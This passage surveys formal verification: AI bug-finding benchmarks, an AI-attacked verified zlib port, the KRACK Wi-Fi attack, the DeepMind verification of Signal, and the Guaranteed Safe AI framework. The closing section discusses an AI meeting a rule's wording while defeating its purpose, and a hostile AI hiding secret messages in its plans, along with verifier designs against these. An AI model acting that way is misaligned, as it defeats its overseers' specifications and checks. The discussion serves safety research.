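Anthropic's study of logic bugs, published in December 2026, measured how much it helps a model to know the rule that the code violates. The benchmark contained 21 bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, in four open-source projects: the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression programs zstd and Brotli. In half of the trials, the researchers gave the model the rule, such as a condition that should always hold between two values. In the other half, the model had to infer it from the source code.

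The model, Claude Mythos 5, never saw the repair. Help Net Security explains that it could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per fault, and a fault counted as found if one of these inputs made the original and the repaired program behave differently. The researchers tried four methods:

| Method | Found with the rule supplied | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 21 | 8 |
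| Code review by an AI agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 2 confirmed | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 1 | 0 |

In an informal proof, the model writes a prose argument that the code obeys the rule, without using a proof checker. A step it cannot justify may indicate a fault. Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols for inputs and uses a solver to work out which inputs lead to each path through the code. In that trial, the model found 13 faults by reading the code, but the symbolic engine could confirm only two.

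When the model is given no rule to prove, it first has to guess what the code should do. If it bases that guess on what the code already does, the proof will succeed and the fault will remain. Code review depends less on having one exact statement to prove, which may explain why it did better than proof when the model had no rule.

The drop from 21 to 8 probably overstates the benefit of a written specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke, which also showed the model where to look. A developer who writes down every rule for SQLite would produce a long list, and the model would have to check the code against all of them. Even so, an attempted proof can catch only violations of the rule it tries to prove. The 21 faults did not have to cause crashes, and the contract for the 123 libraries would permit any that didn't.

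Newer models are better at inferring rules. In code review without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 faults, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of this improvement comes from memory of the faults. When the researchers asked about the faults without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 disclosed up to 2024, but at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Of the nine faults that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so newer models still did better, but by less than on the full set of 21.

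The runs also found 316 other bugs in these old versions, and the maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 of them. The code review method that found the Caliptra flaw also found a flaw in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of certain files.

An AI can also test the rules it infers instead of proving them. Anthropic built an agent that reads a function's documentation and existing tests, works out rules the function should obey, and looks for inputs that break them. Anthropic ran the agent on more than 100 popular Python packages. In one package, the agent inferred a correct rule and found a real fault in a random-number function, but its proposed repair was wrong because the fault came from a numerically unstable calculation.

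Stating a rule formally and trying to prove it can reveal design flaws before there is any code to check. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes AI-assisted verification of a rule for the Monad blockchain that is meant to ensure people can pay their fees. The team started with only a design document. Within a few weeks, while trying to prove in Rocq that fees would always be covered, it found that the design was faulty because it checked only the sender's balance. The first completed proof was about a model of the checks, so a programming mistake in the C++ code could still have broken the guarantee. The team later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model.

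### A fault in a program that AI had verified

In April 2026 *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported what happens when one AI attacks a program that others have proved correct. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, without human help. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

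This requirement is natural but weak by itself. Two functions that leave the data unchanged satisfy it without compressing anything, and so does a pair that uses a private format no other program can read. The proofs for lean-zip therefore also cover parts of the standard format.

The author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, first removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, tried more than 105 million inputs, and found no memory faults in the verified code. It called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

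It did find two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives had no theorems, because nobody had asked for a proof. It accepted whatever size the archive stated for its contents, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could make the program request that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

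The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Lean's proofs treat numbers as unbounded and assume the runtime is correct, so this was a model error, like Hoare's machine with only four integers. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that point, and any program written in Lean could inherit it.

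## The Signal messaging protocol

The contracts for the 123 libraries forbid crashes, but a messaging program that never crashes can still let a stranger read every message. Its contract has to describe an attacker and limit what the attacker can learn. Cryptographers have proved such contracts for decades, mostly for protocols, the rules by which devices agree on keys and exchange messages. The proof usually covers a simplified version of the design, and programmers write the code separately. For Wi-Fi, the simplified version left out a step that affected security.

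### The Wi-Fi attack that contradicted no proof

WPA2 is the standard that has encrypted most Wi-Fi traffic since the mid-2000s. In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a proof about its handshake, the four messages with which a laptop and a router agree on a key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven disclosed KRACK, the key reinstallation attack, which affected almost every device with Wi-Fi. It works like this:

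1. The laptop and the router exchange random numbers, and each computes the same session key.
2. The router sends the third message, which tells the laptop to start using the key.
3. The laptop installs the key, sends the fourth message and begins to transmit data. It numbers its packets from 1. For each packet it turns the key and the number into a string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines this with the data.
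4. An attacker between the two devices holds back the fourth message. The router concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
5. The laptop installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from 1 again.

The laptop now uses the same keystream twice. Suppose the keystream is 1011 and the first packet is 0110. The laptop combines them by writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and sends 1101. After the reinstallation it encrypts 1100 with the same keystream and sends 0111. The attacker combines the two intercepted strings and gets 1010, the same result as combining the two original packets, because the keystream cancels out. If the attacker can guess that the first packet was 0110, perhaps because every laptop sends it on connecting, they can combine it with 1010 to recover the second packet, 1100.

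The Stanford proof had established that the session key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is, and both remain true during the attack. But the proof did not model the installation of the key, so it could not rule out that a laptop installs the same key twice. The encryption method had its own proof, which assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key. In assume-guarantee terms, this was an assumption that the handshake did not guarantee.

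The standard required devices to accept the repeated message, so a laptop that followed it exactly was vulnerable. Windows and the iPhone escaped the main form of the attack because their software violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message. The attack was worst on some Android and Linux devices, whose software followed a remark in the standard and erased the key from memory after first installing it. The second installation then used a key consisting only of zeros.

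Vanhoef and Piessens's discovery led device makers to patch their software. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model that includes key installation and lets the attacker exploit repeated numbers. They proved that the patched design resists such attacks.

A proof about the laptop's machine code would have had to include the key's installation, because the code performs that step. But the proof would still have succeeded if the contract required only that the session key stay secret. Preventing KRACK takes a model detailed enough to include the installation and a contract that covers the data as well as the key.

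### What Signal promises

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. It is meant to provide four main guarantees. Only the two people in a conversation can read a message (confidentiality), and each knows that the messages come from the other (authentication). If someone copies the keys from a phone, earlier messages stay safe (forward secrecy), and later ones become safe again after a while (post-compromise security).

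All four depend on a way for two phones to agree on a secret while others listen. In a toy version, Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks the secret 7, divides 5^7 by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 17. Bob picks the secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. Alice then computes the remainder of 10^7, and Bob computes the remainder of 17^3. Both get 14, which is their shared secret. A listener who has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10 can find the secrets by trial because the numbers are so small. Signal uses elliptic curves and much larger numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find those secrets on an ordinary computer.

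The phones turn the first shared secret into a chain of keys. For each message, a one-way function computes a message key and the next link from the current link, and the phone then deletes what it no longer needs. A thief who copies the current link cannot compute earlier ones, which gives forward secrecy. But the thief can compute all the later ones, so the phones keep exchanging fresh secrets and mixing them into the chain. Signal calls this mechanism a ratchet because the keys move only forwards.

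A large quantum computer could work out Alice's 7 from the 17 she sent, even if the numbers were full-size. Spies could therefore record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have such a machine. According to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*, Signal responded by adding a ratchet based on ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers. Signal calls the combination of old and new ratchets the Triple Ratchet, and an attacker must now break both methods. The new keys can exceed 1,000 bytes, compared with 32 for the old ones, so the phones send them in small pieces along with ordinary messages. The handshake that starts a conversation, PQXDH, also combines old and new methods. It works even if Bob's phone is offline, because he has already left keys on a server.

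### Forward secrecy as a formula

"Past messages stay safe" is not yet a contract, because it doesn't define "past", "safe" or what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker controls the network and can read, delay, delete, alter and invent messages. At certain moments the attacker can also copy all the keys on one of the phones. For a message m, let start(m) be the moment when the phones began their latest complete exchange of fresh secrets before m, and let end(m) be the moment when both have deleted every key that could decrypt m. In simplified form, the two promises about stolen keys become one statement:

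learned(m) → there is a moment t with start(m) ≤ t ≤ end(m) and copied(t)

that is, an attacker who ever learns m must have copied keys from a phone between these two moments. The upper limit expresses forward secrecy, and the lower limit expresses post-compromise security.

For example, suppose the phones exchange fresh secrets at 11:50 and again at 12:10, and a thief copies the keys from Bob's phone at 12:00.

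| Message | Critical period | Does the contract protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent and read at 11:55 | 11:50 to 11:55 | Yes, by forward secrecy |
| Sent at 11:56 but held up in the network until 12:30 | 11:50 to 12:30 | No |
| Sent and read at 12:05 | 11:50 to 12:05 | No |
| Sent and read at 12:15 | 12:10 to 12:15 | Yes, by post-compromise security |

Bob's phone has to keep what it needs to decrypt the 11:56 message until that message arrives, so an attacker who controls the network can lengthen the critical period by delaying delivery. The exchange at 12:10 must also take place between the two phones themselves, because a thief who uses the stolen keys to impersonate Bob can supply false "fresh" secrets, and the conversation may then never recover. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that Signal's documentation distinguishes recovery after a theft from a situation in which the attacker keeps access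 to the secrets.

The formula also guarantees less than many users would expect, because it covers only messages the attacker intercepted in encrypted form. If Bob's app keeps his chat history, someone who takes over his phone at 12:00 can scroll up and read the message from 11:55, even though the protocol correctly deleted its key.

Cryptographers define "learned" in two ways. In a symbolic model, messages are expressions and the attacker can apply only listed rules, such as "from an encrypted message and its key, obtain the message". The proof shows that no sequence of these rules produces m. Such proofs are comparatively simple, but they treat encryption as perfect unless the model includes rules for its weaknesses. A model without a rule for repeated keystreams would have missed KRACK even if it had included the second installation of the key.

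A computational model works with actual strings of bits. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the phone tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. Confidentiality means that for every attacker with limited computing power

|P(correct guess) − ½| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. An attacker who guesses right three times out of four has an advantage of ¼ and has broken the encryption, even without being able to read a single word. The messages must have equal length because encryption doesn't fully hide how long a message is. The proof shows that anyone who wins this game could also break one of the underlying cryptographic methods, which the contract assumes nobody can do.

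### AlphaProof Code

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had taken four weeks to prove security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Researchers had previously proved properties of versions of Signal and other protocols that they wrote for the purpose.

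The work went roughly as follows:

1. Human experts and AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and the experts reviewed the result.
2. Agents wrote a formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, and of how a Linux process behaves. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* lists registers, memory and system calls among its contents.
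3. Agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon proved that the protocol, as described in Lean, has the security properties. This took just over 1.2 million lines.
4. They proved that the compiled program behaves as the description of the protocol requires, which took another 5.3 million lines.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to look at again.

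The prover agents worked without supervision, but the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent couldn't succeed by proving a weaker theorem.

The proof of the binary is more than four times as long as the proof of the protocol because machine code contains none of the concepts people use to describe Signal. A step in the protocol description can be as short as "derive the next key from the current one". In the compiled program, this step is a long series of instructions that move bytes between registers and memory. The proof has to show that they compute the right key, don't overwrite anything else and put the result where the next step will read it. As with the 123 libraries, the proof is about machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

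The agents produced 6.5 million lines in four weeks, or more than 200,000 lines a day, so each day's output was about as long as the whole first proof of seL4. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, sum up the work as "over three million lines", so the total seems to depend on what one counts. The roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description matter more to a sceptic, because the proofs rely on them and an error in any of them could undermine the result. They make up only one line in 250 but are still a lot to read, nearly ten times the size of the proof-carrying-code checker that Appel and colleagues built for the Sparc.

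The one per cent figure is harder to interpret. If it refers to all the Lean text, people had about 65,000 lines to review. The agents chose these lines, so the audit could miss an error the agents failed to recognise. Lean checks the proofs regardless of what the agents mark, and the experts read the specifications separately, so the audit is not the main protection.

The same work would also have taken longer than four weeks from scratch. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code made the analysis faster. Google charged Signal nothing and hasn't disclosed what it spent, so nobody outside the company can compare its spending with the cost of a human team.

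### What the different proofs cover

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof covers a future attacker with a quantum computer, but establishes only that the handshake secret stays confidential.

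In the toy example, such an attacker gets one more rule, which lets it obtain Alice's 7 from the 17 she sent. The proof then shows that the attacker still can't obtain the handshake secret, because the secret also depends on ML-KEM and the attacker has no such rule for ML-KEM. This is what someone worried about recorded conversations most wants to know. But the symbolic model assumes ML-KEM is unbreakable, so the proof can't show how hard it is to break.

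PQXDH doesn't give authentication the same protection. Libnanews points out that authentication still relies on an assumption about what ordinary computers can't do, so someone with a quantum computer could impersonate Bob at the start of a new conversation. An attacker can't do this until such a machine exists, and recording today's traffic wouldn't help, so it was reasonable for Signal to deal with confidentiality first.

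### Two old faults put back

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, welcomes the project and quotes WIRED's description of it as further independent validation of the protocol. But a specification that was too weak would also have produced successful proofs and no vulnerabilities. To test whether their specification could distinguish good code from bad, the researchers restored two faults that Signal's developers had repaired long ago and compiled test versions containing them.

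In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is much better evidence of a fault than a failed attempt to prove the program correct. For example, suppose a faulty program computed the first message key from the numbers that the phones send each other, 17 and 10 in the toy version, instead of from the shared secret, 14. Anyone who had intercepted the two numbers could compute the key and read Alice's first message without copying anything from either phone. This attack can be written out as a series of steps that Lean can check. It is a counterexample to the formula above because learned(m) is true and copied(t) is false at every moment.

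The test rules out any specification weak enough to accept either fault. But it covers only two faults, and the researchers knew about both. Putting old faults back won't reveal a missing rule that nobody thought of. The WPA2 proofs, for example, could have passed a similar test without mentioning key installation.

### The work that went into specifications

The researchers' main lesson, quoted by Tom's Hardware, is that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications, and they say this is especially true of cryptography. A contract against crashes is the same for an image decoder and an XML parser, but a contract for a messaging protocol has to specify what the attacker can do, when a stolen key stops being useful and which attacks don't count because no protocol could prevent them. The proof is worthless if the contract allows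 the attacker too little, and no proof exists if it allows too much, such as copying the key while the phone is using it.

They also found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature". A published analysis can describe a step in a sentence and omit the details, but a program has to do something definite with every byte. Trying to prove that the two agree therefore exposes each gap in the description.

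In 2023 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Charlie Jacomme, Franziskus Kiefer and Signal's Rolfe Schmidt found an example of such a gap in the first published specification of the PQXDH handshake. The keys Bob leaves on the server include an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key, both signed. The specification didn't require the two kinds of key to be encoded differently as bytes. If they looked alike, a malicious server could give Alice the elliptic-curve key in place of the post-quantum one, and the signature would still be valid. Alice would then lose the protection against quantum computers without noticing. Signal's own code was safe because its keys can't be confused in this way. Another company could have followed the specification and still produced a vulnerable app, and Signal changed the specification.

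In that case the code was better than the written specification. Verifying only the specification would have turned up an attack that didn't work on Signal. The next implementer could have copied the flaw from the specification if only the code had been verified. Comparing the two is laborious, but the seL4 team also found the errors in its contract this way.

### Outside the contract

Some press reports claimed more than the researchers proved. Tom's Hardware calls the work a complete formal proof of the code behind Signal's encryption, and ETV Bharat says it reaches the exact code that runs on devices. EconoTimes gives a narrower account. The researchers verified a small command-line program, compiled for Linux and linked with libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. Signal's Android app is a different program, so the proof doesn't automatically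 apply to it, even if the phone has the same type of processor. The theorem doesn't cover group chats either.

The protocol's security depends on how keys are generated. A change to the Linux distribution Debian, discovered in 2008, had left its random-number generator with so little randomness that it could produce only about 32,000 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A messaging program with that fault could follow the protocol perfectly and still be insecure. Theorems that assume unpredictable keys would remain true, but they would not apply to that program.

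The proofs make two kinds of assumptions about the low-level cryptography. The first is that the code for a method such as ML-KEM computes what the standard prescribes. This could be proved. The second is that nobody can break the method itself, which rests on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard. No one has proved this for any encryption method of the kind Signal uses. Preventing leaks through the processor's timing requires a contract that the chip must meet.

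Authentication connects a message with a key, not with a person. Alice's phone gets Bob's key from a server, and if the server supplies someone else's key, the protocol will securely connect her to the wrong person. Signal users can detect this by comparing a "safety number", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

The app around the library has access to every message before encryption and after decryption. As Tom's Hardware points out, a proof of this type probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages. A similar case came to light in 2025, when a photograph showed the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, using a modified version of Signal made by TeleMessage. This version sent copies of messages to an archive, as its customers wanted. A hacker then broke into TeleMessage's systems and obtained some of the messages without having to break the encryption between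 the phones.

A malicious update has the same effect on people who use the genuine app. The theorem is about one compiled program, and an update replaces that program with another. If someone who controlled the update process distributed a version that leaks keys, the theorem would still be true of the old program but would not apply to the new one. Phones could in principle require a new proof with each update, as in proof-carrying code, but that proof would have to cover the whole app, including the parts that display and store messages, for which nobody has written a specification.

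### Other proofs about Signal

Signal already had some proofs that are kept up to date as its own code changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the verification company worked with Signal on the new post-quantum ratchet. The proofs run automatically whenever a developer submits a change, and they report an error if the change breaks an invariant, which could, for instance, make the program crash. They cover only the core of the ratchet's code, and much of what they show is that it doesn't crash. AlphaProof Code proved far stronger properties of more code, but only for one version. For an app that changes every few weeks, weaker proofs that run after every change may prevent more faults than stronger ones that are never repeated. Ideally Signal would have strong proofs that also run after every change, but that will largely depend on whether agents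 can quickly repair millions of lines of proof each time.

Signal is also involved in Signal Shot, a project that aims to verify both the protocol and its code in public. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is represented by Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for provable contracts. The project uses Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Verifying the Rust code instead of a binary allows one proof to serve Android, iPhones and desktop computers, but one has to trust Aeneas and the compiler for each platform. Signal's participation also means that people who know what the protocol is for can help write the specification.

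Microsoft is working on verifying the cryptographic layer that AlphaProof Code assumes is correct. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Verified code has been released for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a standard method of computing digital fingerprints. The specifications follow the published standards, so they leave much less room for argument than a specification like "past messages stay safe". Signal uses a different implementation of ML-KEM, so it can't adopt the result directly, but the same method could be used to prove one of AlphaProof Code's assumptions.

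WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but Meta doesn't publish the app's source code, so outsiders can't compare it with a specification as they can with libsignal. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) combines verification with monitoring for models of both Signal and WhatsApp. Monitoring compares a running program's behavior with what a model permits, so it can reveal a deviation without access to the source. It can't show that the next message will obey the model, or detect a leak through an unmonitored channel.

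Chaudhuri, who led the DeepMind project with Pushmeet Kohli, told WIRED there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. Signal was a favourable place to start because its protocol is publicly documented, cryptographers have argued about its properties for a decade, and its own engineers had begun to verify the code. A hospital's appointment system has none of these advantages, and the people who know what it must keep secret, and from whom, have probably never written it down.

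## Guaranteed safe AI: writing a specification of harm

Signal's contract only has to specify what an attacker must not learn. An AI that plans, buys and repairs things on people's behalf needs a broader contract that specifies what counts as harming them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) proposed a framework for such contracts. David Dalrymple was running a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His 16 co-authors included Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had written the 2023 proposal for provable contracts.

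They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They would rather follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

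### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes what could happen if the AI acts in a certain way, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier works out how likely the AI is to violate the specification according to the model. In simplified form, the guarantee is

P(π violates S) ≤ ε for every P in m

Here π is the AI's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. S is the specification, m is the world model, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of violating S. An outright proof of safety is the case ε = 0. The model m contains many probability distributions P because nobody can quantify some kinds of uncertainty.

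Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a pavement. Tests show that its brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, but nobody knows how often a child will run in front of it. A collision happens only if a child runs out and the brakes fail, so its probability ranges from 0 if children never run out to 1 in 10,000 if one always does. The guarantee must hold however often children run out, so the lowest probability the verifier can certify is 1 in 10,000 per crossing. The aircraft proofs treat the pilot in the same way, by allowing any acceleration that complies with the advice.

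Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and an automated search for inputs that cause failures is level 4. A level 6 verifier would cover every input if it ran forever, and a level 8 verifier can also measure how much is left to check. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. The paper calls for level 8 or higher. The verifier can check each plan the AI proposes, so the AI may be a neural network that nobody understands.

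### Ranking models and specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also ranks world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it were built, regardless of how feasible it is to build.

| Level | World model | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | No extra work |
| 1 | A simulator that nobody can inspect | Train it on data |
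| 2 | A learned collection of theories about causes and their probabilities | Infer them from data, then check that known scientific models rank as plausible |
| 3 | Theories of the same kind that experts have fully audited | Have language models write them as readable programs, for experts to review |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics | Build it by hand, or in layers from particles upwards |
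| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Restrict the specification to things that don't depend on the world |

Neither the first nor the last row has a world model. The first row, "The robot never sends its motor a speed command above 1 metre per second", doesn't need one because it is a claim about the robot's output and can hold whatever the world is like. The last row, "The robot never hits anyone", needs a model of people but doesn't have one.

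| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language, as interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts, such as "person" |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from parts that an AI wrote and people audited |
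| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every situation |

The contracts for seL4, for following another car and for aircraft are at level 3. Engineers routinely write such rules for machines with a limited job. For machines with broader jobs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider learning the specification from people's behaviour, but even unlimited data may not show what someone wants. If a woman always takes the left-hand path, she may like the view or be avoiding a dog on the right. Both explanations fit every walk she has taken, but once the dog is gone, only the first gives her a reason to keep left.

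The authors also want AI to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. Finding these cases is a good use of AI because a person can judge a concrete case more easily than a page of logic. However, comparing two candidates cannot reveal a requirement that both leave out.

### Three contracts

Suppose a drone must stay out of a mapped volume Z above a hospital, so that helicopters can land there:

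□ (the drone is outside Z)

Z is a list of coordinates, so the rule is exact. The drone knows only its measured position, which may be wrong by 10 metres. If it flies at 20 m/s, takes 1 second to respond and slows by 5 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, so it must start braking when it measures its distance from Z as 70 metres. With these limits on error and braking, it is straightforward to prove that the drone stays outside Z. But staying outside Z is only a substitute for the real goal, which is to avoid endangering helicopters. A drone that hovers just outside Z in a helicopter's path obeys the contract, and so does one that drops a parcel that the wind carries into Z. If the hospital moves its landing pad and nobody updates the map, Z will still surround the old pad instead of the new one.

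The second contract tells a DNA synthesis machine to refuse every sequence on a list L:

□ (the order is in L → the machine refuses it)

A computer can check this rule exactly too, but being on the list is only a substitute for being dangerous. The rule misses any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and it turns away a laboratory with a good reason to order a listed one. Dalrymple and colleagues word their own example more broadly. Their machine rejects whatever "could be used" to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accepts what has potential to benefit health. This is closer to what people want, but the result depends almost entirely on how "could" is interpreted, and many sequences will fit both descriptions.

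Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board would draw up, to a list of forbidden ones. He explains this in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors. If the board's knowledge has gaps, a list of permitted sequences holds up harmless research, whereas a list of forbidden ones lets something dangerous through.

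The third contract is the one people have in mind when they talk about safe AI:

P(the AI causes serious harm to a person) ≤ ε

Only the "≤ ε" is exact. To make the rest computable, an engineer might count deaths and hospital admissions within 30 days. That would leave out someone the AI cheats out of their savings and someone who falls ill ten years later. It would also include a patient admitted for an operation that the AI was right to recommend.

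### Harm in a power cut

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formal definition of harm, which they call only a starting point. It gives each outcome a score from 0 to 1 and sets a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one.

Suppose an AI runs a region's electricity grid, and on a cold evening there is too little power. It can cut off district A or district B for two hours, or do nothing and let the grid collapse. A normal evening scores 0.9, which is the default.

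| Action | District A | District B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Cut off B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If we apply the definition to each district separately, every option causes harm, so an AI that must never cause harm has no permitted action. For example, cutting off A leaves its residents below the default, and cutting off B would have spared them. If we apply the definition to the average, cutting off A is harmless, because no alternative has a higher average. But in an average, small gains for many people can offset a terrible loss for a few.

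In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a different example of a specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. By this standard, cutting off A is acceptable, since even A's residents do better than in a collapse. Cutting off both districts for a whole day is also acceptable if it leaves each with a score of 0.3. The choice of default matters as much as the comparison. In a country where power cuts are common, someone might set the default at 0.5, and then cutting off A would harm nobody on the first reading either.

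Even with an agreed definition, the model may leave out the consequences that matter. A model of the grid contains loads and voltages, but perhaps not the man in district A who depends on an electric ventilator, or the candles people light in the dark. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the chance that it is wrong is at most δ at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps remains safe with a probability of at least

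(1 − δ)^n

With δ at 1 in 1,000, this is 99 per cent for 10 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. The paper therefore suggests guarantees for short periods, after which the AI needs a new one or a simple backup system takes over. But a hundred 10-step guarantees together give the same 37 per cent as one 1,000-step guarantee, so renewals help only if each one uses new observations to correct the model. Somebody also has to estimate δ, which is hardest for unforeseen effects.

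A modeller can account for unpredictable people by letting the people in the model do anything. This makes the model safer to rely on but the contract harder to satisfy. In one future the model permits, the AI cuts the power and a resident of A falls down the stairs in the dark. In another, the AI restores the power and a forgotten stove starts a fire. A contract with ε = 0 would therefore forbid both cutting the power and restoring it, as well as most of an electricity company's daily operations.

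Setting ε above 0 permits ordinary actions again, but the contract must say what the limit applies to. If the limit is one in a million for each action, an AI that takes a million actions a day could cause one serious injury a day on average. Keeping the chance of any injury below 1 per cent for a year would mean limiting the risk of each action to about 1 in 37 billion, calculated by simply adding up the risks. No one could measure such a small risk directly, so the estimate would have to come from the model.

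People also disagree about which harms are worse. Suppose three equally large groups of residents rank three policies: sharing the cuts equally, sparing the district with the hospital, and sparing the factories.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Share | Hospital | Factories |
| Group 2 | Hospital | Factories | Share |
| Group 3 | Factories | Share | Hospital |

Two groups out of three prefer sharing to sparing the hospital, two prefer sparing the hospital to sparing the factories, and two prefer sparing the factories to sharing, so majority rule gives no answer. For this reason, Ammann's plan lists bargaining methods and public deliberation as research topics. A formal specification does have one political advantage, which Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise. Outsiders can read and object to it, whereas they cannot read the values a company has trained into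 a neural network.

The last obstacle grows with the AI's ability. Suppose the residents agree that no home may be without power for more than two hours at a time. The AI could meet this rule while giving district A only one minute of power every two hours all night. Dalrymple and colleagues relate such problems to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If one plan in a million meets the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, an engineer who compares ten plans will probably not find one, but an AI that searches a billion will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them if it is the cheapest plan overall.

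As a partial remedy, the authors propose using only specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI told to "keep the grid between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz" has nothing more to gain once the grid is in that range, while one told to "keep it as close to 50 as possible" can always gain from a little more effort. This removes one reason for extreme plans, but an AI that must also save money still has a reason to look for the cheapest plan that the wording allows.

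Ammann's reply adds a defence against an AI that hides something in its answer, such as a secret message in the order of the switching operations. The verifier would demand a proof that the plan is safe and that no other plan meets the specification. The AI could then only give that plan or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. This is an elegant way to limit a hostile AI, but it doesn't fix a badly worded specification. If the specification has a gap, the only plan that satisfies it may be the one with the one-minute interruptions.

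### What the critics and the defenders concede

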